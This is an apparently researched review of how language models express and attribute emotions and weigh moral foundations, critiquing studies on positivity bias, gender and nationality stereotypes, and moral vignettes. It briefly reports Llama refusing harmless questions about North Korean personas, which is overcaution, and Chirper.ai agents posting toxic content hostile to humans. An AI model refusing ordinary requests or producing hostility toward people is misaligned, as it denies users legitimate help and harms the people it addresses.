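Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, found the same cheerfulness in simulated group chats. They had eight models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek role-play conversations in chatrooms. A program that scores text by its positive and negative words rated these conversations more positive than two collections of chats between paid human participants. The models also used fewer words of disagreement and negation. In another test, with a small Llama model, the tone became more positive as the group grew from five participants to 32.

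OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was a partial exception, since its messages were no more positive than those in one of the two human collections. Messages from DeepSeek's reasoning model were also less positive than those from the models that didn't reason before answering. Two models are too few to establish that reasoning is the cause. But reasoning models have since become standard, so results from older chatbots may overstate how positive current chatbots' writing is.

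The human chats are an imperfect baseline because they were mostly friendly conversations between strangers whom researchers had paid to talk, and some of the models' topics were different. Still, *Decoding AI Authorship* (2026) reports a similar positivity bias in a very different task, in which GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet imitated poets and politicians.

For *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) collected 232,000 posts from the first 12 days of Moltbook, a Reddit-like platform where AI agents post to one another, which opened in January 2026. A classifier rated 66.6% of the posts as neutral, 19.5% as positive and 13.9% as negative. Anger was the top emotion in only 63 posts, or 0.03%. That is very low, but Brach and colleagues didn't run the same classifier on human posts. Many of the agents' posts were also about cryptocurrency or promoted the agents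 themselves, and people might not write angrily about those topics either.

Posts on an older site, Chirper.ai, were less peaceful. Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, analyzed 7 million posts that 32,000 agents wrote there between April 2023 and May 2024. They found that 31% of the agents had posted something toxic at least once, and that hostility toward humans was a recurring theme. One toxic post is a low bar for agents that averaged more than 200 posts each, but models can clearly produce hostile text in some settings. Posts that GPT-4o mini classed as conservative contained more anger, disgust and fear than those it classed as liberal, but an angry tone may itself have led the model to class a post as conservative.

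### Why readers often accept model text as human

People are much worse than trained classifiers at spotting the difference. Bouleimen and colleagues took real Reddit threads on everyday subjects such as food, sports and relationships, and had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B write a replacement for every comment, at about the original length and in the same place in the thread. They showed the human and model versions side by side to 203 people, who had to pick the human one. Participants were right 61% of the time overall. Their accuracy was 66% with GPT-4o but only 56% with Llama 3, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

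This is compatible with a large gap in tone, because tone in the sense of affective alignment is a property of a whole collection of texts, and a reader sees only a few of them. Suppose that 5% of people's comments are hostile and only 1% of a model's are. In 2,000 comments from each, the difference between 100 hostile comments and 20 is hard to miss. But a reader who sees one comment that isn't hostile learns almost nothing about who wrote it. If the reader initially thought a person and the model were equally likely to have written it, the probability that the model did rises only from 50% to 51%.

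This can't be the full explanation, since Pagan and colleagues' classifier also judged replies one at a time. But the classifier had first been trained on many labeled replies from the model it was judging, and the human readers had no such practice. The topic probably mattered too, since a mild, agreeable comment is normal in a thread about food and may stand out more in an argument about politics.

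Bouleimen and colleagues also asked participants how they had recognized the models' threads. Most of those who had been right at least 80% of the time mentioned style. About a fifth said that the commenters lacked personality or agreed with each other too much, and 14% mentioned politeness. Fewer than 2% mentioned general positivity, the trait that stands out most when researchers measure sentiment across thousands of messages.

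### When people write with a model's help

Much model-written text reaches the public through people, who decide what to post and may use a model only for the wording. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) looked for the effects of this on r/politics after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. They measured how comments changed between the three months before that date and the three months after, subtracted the change across the same date a year earlier, and attributed the remainder to ChatGPT. Their data include 6.9 million posts and comments.

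They scored each comment's political slant from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative), using phrases that Democrats or Republicans had favored in Congress in 2021. Compared with the year before, comments by liberal-leaning authors moved 0.003 to the left and those by conservative-leaning authors moved 0.0026 to the right. Hostility fell by about 0.004, from an average of about 0.504, and toxicity fell by about 0.002, from an average of about 0.173, though the fall in toxicity is significant only at the 10% level. Positions appear to have moved apart while the discussion became very slightly more civil.

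Wang and colleagues call the change in slant substantial because it would move a typical partisan comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. But at least half of all comments score exactly 0, so even a tiny shift would move a comment past many others.

A more serious problem is that the movement apart may be an artifact. Wang and colleagues labeled people liberal or conservative based on comments posted between June and November 2021, and the last three of those months are also the "before" months of their comparison year. Some people will have been labeled because of a few unusually partisan comments, and their later comments would look milder whatever happened, an effect called regression to the mean.

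The published estimates look a lot like it. After November 2021, liberal-leaning authors moved 0.0029 toward the right, and after November 2022 they hardly moved. The apparent effect of ChatGPT is the difference between a drift toward the center in one year and no drift in the next. Conservative-leaning authors show nearly the same pattern in reverse. The effect is also largest among people who seldom comment, whose labels rest on the least evidence. Wang and colleagues do say their result is relative to the previous year's trend. They also found no such effect when they moved the supposed release date earlier. This counts against some rival explanations, such as the 2022 midterm elections, but doesn't remove the overlap.

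Wang and colleagues couldn't observe who had used ChatGPT, so they inferred it from the text. They treated long comments, passive verbs and wording that the older model GPT-2 could easily predict as signs of a model's help. They also used OpenAI's 2019 detector, which estimates the probability that a human wrote a text. For some analyses, they counted the 30% of comments with the lowest probabilities as model-assisted.

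This detector works poorly on Reddit comments. It gives the average comment a 29% probability of being human, although three of the four three-month periods in the data predate ChatGPT. One comment in the paper certainly contains ChatGPT's writing, because its author said so, and the detector gives it a 13% probability of being human. Since a quarter of all comments score below 1%, this one probably falls on the human side of the cutoff.

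Wang and colleagues argue that errors on single comments average out over millions of them. That is true of random errors, but a detector that mistakes a certain style of human writing for a model's will do so consistently. They attribute the growing distance between the parties to model-assisted replies that echo the slant of whatever they answer, but those replies may come from people whose style the detector mistakes for a model's. The method can't show that any particular comment involved a model, or that the people who posted more extreme comments had become more extreme.

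The fall in hostility doesn't depend on the detector, and the overlap in dates affects it less because nobody chose the commenters for being hostile. Its cause is still uncertain. The fall was larger among frequent commenters, whose writing showed little sign of a model's help, and it also appeared in comments the detector classed as human. Wang and colleagues suggest that polite model-written comments changed the forum's norms and that people adapted. But a cause unrelated to ChatGPT, such as the end of the midterm campaign, would also have reduced hostility among people who never used it.

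Wang and colleagues found no notable link between model use and the emotions in Reddit comments. Studies of purely model-written text suggest that the comments would have contained less anger if ChatGPT had written many of them. Perhaps few people used ChatGPT for Reddit in its first three months, or those who did kept their own tone, or the detector misidentified which comments were model-written. They also measured only anger, fear, surprise and sadness, and not optimism or disgust, two of the emotions on which GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had differed most from people.

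## The emotions models attribute to different groups of people

Models can also attribute emotions to people, and the emotion may depend on the person's identity. To test this, researchers give a model a short description of an event and an identity, such as "a woman" or "a person from Zambia", and ask for the main emotion that person would feel. They then change only the identity and ask again.

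Most of these tests use events from the International Survey on Emotion Antecedents and Reactions (ISEAR). *Evidence for Universality and Cultural Variation of Differential Emotion Response Patterning* (Scherer and Wallbott, 1994) used the survey to compare emotions across 37 countries. Nearly 3,000 people, mostly students, described situations in which they had felt joy, fear, anger, sadness, disgust, shame and guilt. Researchers now use a collection of about 7,600 of these descriptions in English, many of them translated, which also records each writer's gender and country. They can therefore check a model's answer against the emotion the person reported.

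The survey asked people to describe an event in which they had felt a given emotion, so the collection contains almost the same number of events for each of the seven emotions, regardless of how often people feel them in daily life. The collection can show whether a model recognizes what someone felt on a particular occasion, but not whether men are angry more often than women.

### Angry men and sad women

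*Angry Men, Sad Women* (Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2 on 7,586 events from the ISEAR dataset. The researchers told each model to take the role of a man or a woman and name the main emotion it would feel. For the event "When I had a serious argument with a dear person", the smallest Llama 2 model answered anger as a man and sadness as a woman. The woman who had described the argument had felt angry.

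Over all five models and three wordings of the prompt, the largest differences followed familiar stereotypes:

| Emotion | Times attributed to men | Times attributed to women |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 13,173 | 7,042 |
| Pride | 3,275 | 1,392 |
| Sadness | 6,886 | 10,635 |
| Joy | 4,415 | 6,520 |
| Fear | 10,604 | 12,589 |

The Llama 2 models' answers differed most by gender. The largest of these models attributed anger to men 3,270 times and to women 645 times. The answers of Mistral-7B and GPT-4 differed less. In 53% of the cases where a model attributed anger to a man, it also attributed anger to a woman. All five models date from 2023, so these counts are now mainly of historical interest.

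### Stereotypes and real differences

The counts alone don't show that the models were wrong, because men and women may differ on average. *Gender and Culture Differences in Emotion* (Fischer, Mosquera and colleagues, 2004) describes a pattern in studies of Western respondents, in which men report more "powerful" emotions such as anger and women report more "powerless" ones such as sadness and fear. A model that reproduced the actual average difference would be describing the groups accurately, but one that invented a difference, exaggerated it, or applied it to every member of a group would be stereotyping.

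Asking a model to name a single emotion makes it likely to exaggerate differences between groups. Suppose that after an argument, 55% of men feel mainly anger and 45% mainly sadness, and that the figures are reversed for women. A model that always names the likelier emotion will answer anger for every man and sadness for every woman, turning a difference of 10 percentage points into one of 100. Yet it will be right 55% of the time, while a model that ignored gender would be right at most 50% of the time. Because high accuracy doesn't rule out stereotyping, researchers also need to compare how often a model names each emotion with how often people report it.

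Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues made this comparison for one model, the middle-sized Llama 2. They restricted its answers to the seven ISEAR emotions and compared them with the emotions the respondents had reported. The model recognized 93% of men's anger but only 49% of women's. When it answered anger for a man, it was right 51% of the time. These figures imply that it named anger for men about 1.8 times as often as men had reported it, and for women about 0.6 times as often as women had. It named sadness for women about 2.1 times as often as women had reported it, and for men about as often as men had.

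Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that the model's answers reflect stereotypes and not people's experiences. This is convincing for the respondents to the ISEAR survey, since the model failed to name anger for half the women who had reported it. But the survey's design made anger the emotion in about one in seven events for both men and women. If men are angry more often in daily life, a model that had learned this correctly would still name anger too often for the men in the survey. The test can't rule out such a difference, although it would have to be very large to explain errors of this size.

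Herbert, Sun and colleagues found much weaker effects in a later experiment, *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025). They took 1,000 captions describing people in photographs, swapped the person's gender, and asked six models to pick all the likely emotions from a list of 26. GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek and TinyLlama showed no statistically significant differences between genders. The other three models each showed one or two, none for anger or sadness.

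Herbert and colleagues count this as gender bias in half the models, but the evidence is weak. They ran 155 significance tests and got four positive results, fewer than the eight or so false positives expected if gender had no effect. The experiment is not strong evidence against bias either. The tests treated the two versions of each caption as unrelated, which makes small changes hard to detect, and opposite changes on different captions would cancel out in the totals.

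The improvement since 2024 may come from newer models or a different question. Herbert and colleagues asked about someone else's feelings and allowed several answers. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues told the models to stay true to a role defined only by gender, which comes close to asking for a stereotype. Neither study ran the same models on both tasks, so their results can't separate the two explanations. Herbert and colleagues also had no data on how men and women really feel in such scenes, so their method would count an accurate difference as bias.

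### Nationality

In *From Anger to Joy* (Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues, 2025), four models (GPT-4o mini and small versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral) took the role of people from 110 countries. For the event "After a big fight with my parents", Gemma answered "anger" in the role of an American and "sadness" in the role of a Zambian. Overall, the models attributed shame more often to people from Asia and the Pacific, fear and joy to Africans, and embarrassment and regret to people from Western countries.

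The models sometimes explain their answers with generalizations about national character. Asked about a heated discussion with a spouse over a new house, Llama 3.2 chose shame for a Chinese person, citing Confucian values of family unity, and anxiety about the relationship for an American. Llama also refused to answer about 6% of the time for countries in Asia and the Pacific, compared with 3% to 4% elsewhere. It refused for North Korea even when the event was getting into a crowded bus.

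For 16 countries, Kamruzzaman and colleagues compared the models' answers with those of ISEAR respondents. Accuracy was between 0.85 and 0.98 for joy and between 0.75 and 0.95 for sadness. It varied much more for anger, from 0.33 for Sweden to 0.66 for Malawi, and for shame, from 0.20 for Australia and the United States to 0.65 for Malawi. They conclude that models handle joy and sadness reliably, but this doesn't follow for sadness. Accuracy here appears to mean the share of sad events that a model labeled as sad, so a model that answered "sadness" to everything would score 1.

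They then added gender, so a model might answer as a man from Malawi. Models attributed more anger and shame to male personas and more sadness and fear to female ones, much as in the 2024 study. They also report that accuracy rose most on anger and disgust for men and on sadness and fear for women. But the published accuracy figures are suspiciously regular. On fear, accuracy falls by exactly 0.01 for men and rises by 0.05 for women in all 16 countries. On sadness, it rises by 0.01 for men in all 16 and by 0.05 for women in 15. Separate measurements on different people's events would almost never match this closely, so someone should rerun the experiment before anyone relies on these figures.

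In *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution*, Turdubaeva and Lee (2026) separated the influence of the country of the person who had an experience from that of the country of the person interpreting it. Earlier studies had mixed the two together. They took 350 events from each of 15 countries and had six models respond to every event in the role of a person from each of those countries, which produced 472,500 answers.

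The country an event came from affected accuracy much more than the role did. GPT-4o's accuracy, averaged over all the roles, ranged from 0.62 on events from China to 0.80 on events from Austria and Malawi. Changing the role moved its average accuracy over all the events only between 0.72 and 0.75. Turdubaeva and Lee attribute the difficulty of some countries' events to culture, but those countries' reports may be shorter, vaguer or more poorly translated.

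If the models' associations with nationality reflected real differences, GPT-4o should do better when its role matches the respondent's country. For Chinese events, matching the role raised accuracy to 0.67 from an average of 0.62. Over all 15 countries, though, accuracy averaged 0.74 both for matching roles and for all pairs, so assigning the right nationality barely helped GPT-4o identify what people had felt.

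The results for roles that don't match are harder to interpret. The prompt asks what the model would feel as a Zambian, for example, and doesn't mention that the event happened to someone in China. An answer that differs from the Chinese respondent's could therefore correctly describe a Zambian's reaction, but Turdubaeva and Lee count it as an error.

Nationality may be a poor guide to emotion. *Evidence for universality in phenomenological emotion response system coherence* (Matsumoto, Nezlek and Koopman, 2007) reanalyzed the ISEAR ratings of emotional experience, expression and bodily sensations, and found that the vast majority of the variation was between people in the same country. Even an accurate national average would therefore be of little use for predicting how one person reacted to one event.

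### Emotions linked to Democrats and Republicans

For political parties, the available evidence concerns which emotions a model links to a party's name, not which emotions it expects the party's supporters to feel. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2025) compared people with Mistral, Llama 3 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku. Both the people and the models had given three associations for each of about 12,000 words, with 100 repetitions per word. The researchers joined associated words into a network, then simulated a signal spreading from "democrat" or "republican" and measured how much of it reached words that evoke each of eight emotions.

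The human network linked anger, disgust, fear and sadness more strongly to Republicans than to Democrats. Mistral's network showed the same pattern, while Llama 3's linked all four more strongly to Democrats. Haiku's was nearly neutral, except that it linked fear more strongly to Republicans. People associated trust more with Democrats, but all three models associated it more with Republicans.

These results depend heavily on how Abramski and colleagues rescaled them, which was necessary because well-connected words receive more of the signal whatever its source. One common method produced the pattern above. With another, all eight emotions in a given network leaned toward the same party, so that people seemed to feel both more joy and more sadness toward Republicans. The researchers report both results but prefer the first, because Plutchik's theory treats joy and sadness as opposites, which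 they would expect people to feel toward opposite parties. This is a weak reason, since people can have stronger feelings of every kind about one party, and choosing a method because its results look right makes those results less informative.

The comparison with humans also has problems. The participants were mostly native English speakers from countries including the United States and Britain, and in Britain "republican" can mean an opponent of the monarchy. The finding that the models disagree with each other is probably more reliable because it doesn't depend on whom the human sample represents, though the rescaling could affect it too.

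### Comparing models with what people say they felt

ISEAR limits people to seven emotions that researchers chose. For *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) instead collected about 33,700 Reddit posts in which people named their own feelings, using 251 different emotion words in all. They hid these words and asked 14 language models to fill them in.

GPT-4o gave the author's exact word 31% of the time, or 36% when the prompt included four similar posts with their answers. Because exact matching counts "thankful" and "grateful" as different answers, the researchers also compared the words' links to eight basic emotions and to positive or negative sentiment. By this measure, GPT-4o matched the author 39% of the time, or 44% with examples. The three best instruction-tuned models overused words such as "anxious", "overwhelmed" and "grateful", and often chose a milder word than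 the author had, such as "angry" for "furious". Strong negative emotion is similarly scarce in the models' own writing.

Some of these errors may be impossible to avoid. Three emotion experts read 213 posts for which GPT-4o's emotion word clearly differed from the author's, without knowing who had chosen which word. By majority vote, they preferred GPT-4o's word 97 times and the author's 89 times. They also often disagreed with one another. A post may not contain enough information for any reader to tell what its author felt, so a plausible answer can still be wrong.

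Shu and colleagues didn't break down their main results by group, so they can't show whether the errors follow stereotypes. On the mood-tagged posts that Smirnov and colleagues used, classifiers made more errors for men, even though they weren't given the author's gender. Leaving identity out of a prompt therefore doesn't guarantee equal treatment. On a separate set of 1,001 event descriptions, human readers also misjudged the writer's emotion more often for men (27.8% of the time) than for women (23.6%). Labels from outside readers are therefore not a neutral standard for judging a model.

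Posts that give the writer's gender and mood would allow a more direct test of stereotyping than ISEAR does, because the writers chose their own moods and no survey fixed how often each one appears. Researchers could have a model predict the mood of each post with and without the writer's gender. If the model had learned a real difference, knowing the gender should improve its predictions, and the moods it predicted for men and women should differ about as much as the moods they chose.

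## The moral concerns models weigh most

Researchers usually measure which moral concerns a model weighs most with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire or the Moral Foundations Vignettes, tests that psychologists wrote for people. In one vignette, a girl violates care by laughing when another student forgets her lines in a school play. Kirgis asked each model to rate how wrong this was from 0 to 4, with only the number on the first line and any comment on the next. Kirgis sent each vignette as a separate request, so earlier answers couldn't influence later ones.

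A model may rate the same vignette 3 on one try and 2 on the next. For models whose answer probabilities were available, Kirgis multiplied each of the three most likely ratings by its probability and added the results. If the probabilities are 0.7 for a rating of 3, 0.2 for a 2 and 0.1 for a 4, the score is 2.9. For the other models, Kirgis averaged ten answers. Kirgis then subtracted the average human rating of each vignette from the model's score and averaged the differences over all the vignettes for one foundation. A positive average means that the model judged those violations more harshly than people did.

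### Early questionnaire results

Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave the questionnaire to Google's PaLM and several versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. They asked each question 50 times, kept the most common answer and computed a score for each of the five foundations. They compared these scores with the average scores of liberals, moderates and conservatives in each of three samples: 1,613 anonymous internet users, 7,226 American college students and 478 South Korean college students. Their distance measure adds up the differences on the five foundations, so 0 means identical profiles.

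Most of the models were closest to conservatives. DaVinci2, a large version of GPT-3, had a distance of 1.23 from the anonymous conservatives and 4.03 from the anonymous liberals. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the training data may have had a slight conservative bias.

These results may show only that early models were bad at the questionnaire. Conservatives rate all five foundations about equally, so a model that barely distinguishes between the foundations will tend to resemble them. DaVinci2's ratings were fairly even across the foundations. Babbage, a much smaller version whose answers were less like people's overall, was closest to conservatives in all three samples.

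Abdulhai and colleagues also say that DaVinci3, which OpenAI is thought to have trained on human feedback, was farther from people than DaVinci2. Their own figures don't support this as a general claim, because DaVinci3 was closer than DaVinci2 to five of the nine groups, including all three Korean ones.

Nunes, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 both the questionnaire and the vignettes. The models' scores on the two tests did not correlate, even though psychologists designed both to measure the same foundations. A model could endorse loyalty as a principle and still rate an act of disloyalty as harmless.

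"Hypocrisy" is a strong word for this, because scores on two tests of the same values can correlate only if the respondents really differ in those values, as people do. Repeated answers from a single model differ mostly by chance, so there is little real variation for the questionnaire to predict.

### Which violations models judge more harshly than people do

Kirgis gave 116 vignettes to 21 models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, the newest from the first half of 2025. The human baseline was the average rating the original American respondents gave each vignette.

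Models and people ranked violations of the foundations in roughly the same order of severity. On average, though, models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less harshly. The largest gap was on loyalty, where OpenAI's models gave especially low ratings. Most models also rated merely unconventional behavior, such as refusing to replace an old rotary phone, as barely wrong. The exceptions were Meta's and xAI's models, which rated it at least as harshly as people did.

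Kirgis describes this as a liberal slant. The pattern on the binding foundations fits, but the high fairness ratings are poor evidence for it, because people's fairness ratings on these vignettes had no clear relation to their politics. Comparing the models with liberal and conservative respondents separately would be a better test.

A separate analysis placed all the models and the human average on a two-dimensional map of their ratings. For almost every company, larger and more capable models were farther from the human average than smaller or earlier ones. Models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were generally closer to it than the more capable recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Kirgis calls the drift away from the human average possibly concerning. However, that average combines people who disagree with one another, and anyone with definite moral views is also some distance from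 it. The more capable models could be moving toward one group's views instead of away from everyone's.

Kirgis suggests that the loyalty gap arises because loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which companies deliberately train for. The wording of the vignettes may also contribute. *Do large language models rank moral values?*, a 2026 test of whether they do so consistently, reprints some of them. In one, the US ambassador jokes in Britain about the stupidity of Americans, and in another a former US general vows never to buy an American product. The raters were Americans judging disloyalty to their own country, and a Canadian might rate these acts as leniently as the models did.

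Kirgis also checked whether the ratings follow the structure of moral foundations theory, which groups care with fairness (the individualizing foundations) and loyalty with authority and sanctity (the binding foundations). As the theory predicts, models that judged loyalty violations harshly also tended to be harsh on authority and sanctity. But care had no strong link to fairness and was strongly linked to authority and sanctity. Some of these links could arise just because some models give higher ratings to everything. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) looked at models' internal activations and found no evidence of a split between individualizing and binding foundations, but the test was too small to rule one out.

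Kirgis acknowledges the main limits. The human ratings come from one sample, which Clifford and colleagues published in 2015, and American attitudes may have changed since then. Each category has only about 17 vignettes. The experiment also can't show what causes the gaps. Models from the same company tended to give similar ratings, as one would expect if the training after pre-training caused the gaps, but Kirgis didn't test this.

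### Other tests and newer models

In *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026) gave 90 vignettes to six models from American, French and Chinese companies, five times each. All six rated violations of care and fairness worse than violations of the binding foundations. The difference ranged from 0.53 points for Grok 3 to 0.93 for Claude. Fairness violations had the highest average rating, at 2.86, and loyalty violations the lowest, at 1.50.

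The agreement between models from three countries isn't evidence of a bias, because the experiment had no human baseline and people also rank the foundations in roughly this order.

Oliver and colleagues used the repeated runs to measure how stable the ratings were. On a scale where 1 means perfectly repeatable, the models scored between 0.51 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) and 0.77 (GPT-4). Loyalty was the least stable foundation on average, with scores from 0.05 to 0.57. This may be partly an artifact, because the measure compares random variation with the differences between vignettes. If a model gives nearly all disloyal acts a similar low rating, even a little random variation will produce a poor score. The low scores are still a reason to be cautious about loyalty results from a single run.

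*Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) tested ten newer models differently, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, by having them choose between pairs of acts. The researchers turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players by their wins and losses. Acts tied to authority had the highest average rating in eight models, and acts tied to loyalty had the highest in the other two. Acts tied to sanctity had the lowest in all ten.

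The differences are small. Averaged over the models, authority was rated 1019, care 994 and sanctity 972. By the standard Elo formula, models would pick an average authority act over an average care act about 54% of the time and over an average sanctity act about 57% of the time. These rankings show which acts a model picks over others, while Kirgis's gaps show how far a model's ratings are from people's, so neither result confirms or refutes the other. Finding out whether the loyalty gap has lasted would require repeating Kirgis's experiment with newer models and a new human sample.

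Vignettes also make moral judgment unusually easy, since each is a single sentence about little except the violation. MINT's review *Language Model Moral Competence* describes two 2025 experiments by Kilov and colleagues. On standard ethical cases, GPT-4o scored higher than non-experts on four of five measures of moral competence. When the researchers mixed the morally relevant facts with irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people. A vignette rating therefore shows how a model judges a violation that someone has already picked out, but it is weak evidence of whether the model would notice the same violation in a long message.

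### Cultures and languages

A common claim is that models' moral views resemble those of educated people in Western countries. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (Powdthavee, 2026) summarizes the evidence that they resemble Western views. Studies covering more than 100 countries found that models' values are most like those of English-speaking and Protestant European societies. When models estimate how much people in different countries care about moral issues, they overestimate it for Western populations and underestimate it for others. Haslett and colleagues found that even Chinese-made models, prompted in Mandarin, answered more like Western populations than like Chinese people.

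Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, found something similar for GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. They placed its answers on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which arranges societies by ten indicators from the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" values, which put security first, to "self-expression" values. Without a persona, the model fell in the secular, self-expressive quarter of the map, as Protestant European countries typically do.

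These studies compare a model with whole countries. The evidence that models resemble educated people in particular comes mainly from opinion surveys such as the one Santurkar and colleagues used, and it concerns Americans.

If models learn moral views from text, the same model might express different concerns in different languages. In *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, Aksoy (2024) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 and Mistral NeMo the revised questionnaire, the MFQ-2, 100 times in each of eight languages. The answers varied considerably with the language. Some models adapted to different contexts, while others showed biases that Aksoy links to the makeup of their training data. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the older questionnaire in six languages and found that care scored fairly high in most, while scores for the other foundations varied much more.

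Such differences may have causes other than moral views. A translated question may be slightly stronger or weaker than the original, and a model may understand some languages less well. A model that misses the "not" in a moral statement will seem to hold the opposite view, and Aksoy notes that early multilingual models had trouble with negation and long sentences, particularly outside English.

Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, separated the effect of the language in which a model reads a dilemma from the effect of the language in which it reasons. They took 847 dilemmas from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole?" forum, where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 from a Chinese collection, and translated each set into the other language. Nine models judged the dilemmas in all four combinations of input and reasoning language. Changing the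 language of the written reasoning shifted verdicts by 7.2 percentage points on average, and changing the language of the dilemma shifted them by 3.5.

In one case, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict, unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English but sided with them in Chinese. However, Li and colleagues made models reason in Chinese by telling them that they were native Chinese speakers. This instruction could evoke a Chinese persona as well as change the language, a possibility the researchers examined in a separate control experiment.

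They also report that models were more lenient than people. On average, the 13 models they tested in a single language blamed the person asking in 39.6% of the Reddit dilemmas, while Reddit users did in 53.6%. For the Chinese dilemmas, the figures were 29.7% and 50%. The Chinese comparison is weak because the 50% comes from converting a multiple-choice benchmark's answer key into verdicts. Reddit users also aren't typical of people in general.

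Powdthavee tested a possible reason for differences between languages. People who live with corrupt officials may come to see a bribe or an unpaid tax as excusable, and a model could pick up this attitude from text in their language. Six leading models rated how acceptable such acts were in nine languages, from Danish to Bengali. In the first study, which collected 48,128 ratings and described the institutions explicitly, none of the predicted effects appeared.

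In a second study, the scenarios left the state of the institutions unclear. Ratings differed more between languages than for ordinary personal dilemmas, but the main comparison Powdthavee had planned in advance, between unclear and explicit descriptions, wasn't statistically significant. A link between the ratings and the quality of countries' institutions emerged only in an exploratory analysis that left out Chinese. The differences were also small. For each scenario, the standard deviation of the nine languages' average ratings was at most about a third of a point on a five-point scale. Changing the language can change a model's moral judgments, but there is little evidence yet that the changes reflect the morality of that language's speakers.

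### Do these tests measure anything stable in a model?

When a psychological test is good, people who score high on it give similar answers if the wording changes slightly, and they tend to behave accordingly outside the test. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) checked whether this holds for 17 models, most of them small or medium-sized open ones, using a test of sexism, a test of racism and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire.

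To test reliability, they measured how many answers stayed the same after a change that shouldn't matter. When they reworded the questions, most models were about as consistent as 150 Americans who took both versions. When they replaced the colon after "Your answer" with a question mark, most models kept at least 75% of their answers. Reversing the order of the answer options changed far more answers. In the worst case, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19% of the sexism questions, close to the roughly 17% expected from answering at random on a six-point scale.

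Jung and colleagues tested validity in two ways. First, they checked whether scores on different tests were related as they are in people. Models that scored higher on racism also tended to score higher on sexism, with a correlation of 0.47. Respect for authority was associated with more "benevolent" sexism, the view that women are pure and need men's protection (0.43), and concern for fairness with less hostile sexism (−0.37). They say these results confirm the expected relationships. But with only 17 models, none of the three correlations is statistically significant by the usual two-sided test, and models from the same family aren't independent cases.

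The other check compared test scores with behavior. The researchers had the models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighborhoods to Black and white home seekers, and advise people on moral dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor work. GPT-4o then judged which foundations the advice upheld. Test scores had at best a weak positive correlation with behavior. For sexism and racism the correlations were negative, so models that scored as less biased tended to show more bias in the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but filled its letters for women with words about warmth.

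This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to predict a model's behavior from a questionnaire. The study's evidence is weaker for morality than its overall conclusion suggests, because it used only one practical task for morality, and a correlation across so few models is imprecise. But people who use the tests need to show that the scores predict behavior, and their best evidence is weak. Abdulhai and colleagues gave GPT-3 prompts that each raised its score on one moral foundation, then asked it to donate to a charity. It gave $145 on average with the loyalty prompt and $88 with the care prompt, which they took as evidence that the scores are related to behavior. However, the prompts could have changed the scores and the donations separately, so the experiment doesn't show that a model's ordinary score predicts its behavior.

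Some of the vignette results hold up despite this criticism. A model that favors low numbers, or whichever option comes first, would give low ratings to every foundation, but Kirgis found that models judged care violations more harshly than people did and loyalty violations less harshly. That pattern probably describes how those models judged short, explicit violations in English. It may not hold for a model's advice or tweets, so researchers have to measure those directly, as He and colleagues did with tweets.

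### Adding an emotion to a moral judgment

The tests so far treat moral judgment as separate from emotion. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) instead had GPT-5.1 add a positive or negative emotion to descriptions of moral situations without changing the act. For instance, someone "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse" buys a purebred puppy instead of adopting one from a shelter. Seven models then rated how acceptable each version was, from 1 to 7.

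On 4,678 contested situations from Reddit, positive emotions usually raised the models' ratings of how acceptable an act was, and negative emotions usually lowered them. The effect was largest in Qwen-3-8B, a small model, whose average rating rose by 1.21 points with a positive emotion and fell by 1.15 with a negative one. GPT-5.1's average rose by 0.12 and fell by 0.24. Some emotions had the opposite effect. Remorse raised the ratings and relief lowered them, which is reasonable, since remorse suggests that a person recognizes a wrong.

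Saim and Jiang also used 1,008 claims about what people deserve, arranged in groups of four. In one group, a woman gives four reasons why she is justified in expecting her boyfriend to take her to dinner. Two are good, such as that it is their anniversary, and two are bad, such as that she cheated on him. The researchers added the same emotion to all four claims and counted a "flip" when the bad reasons then averaged a higher rating than the good ones.

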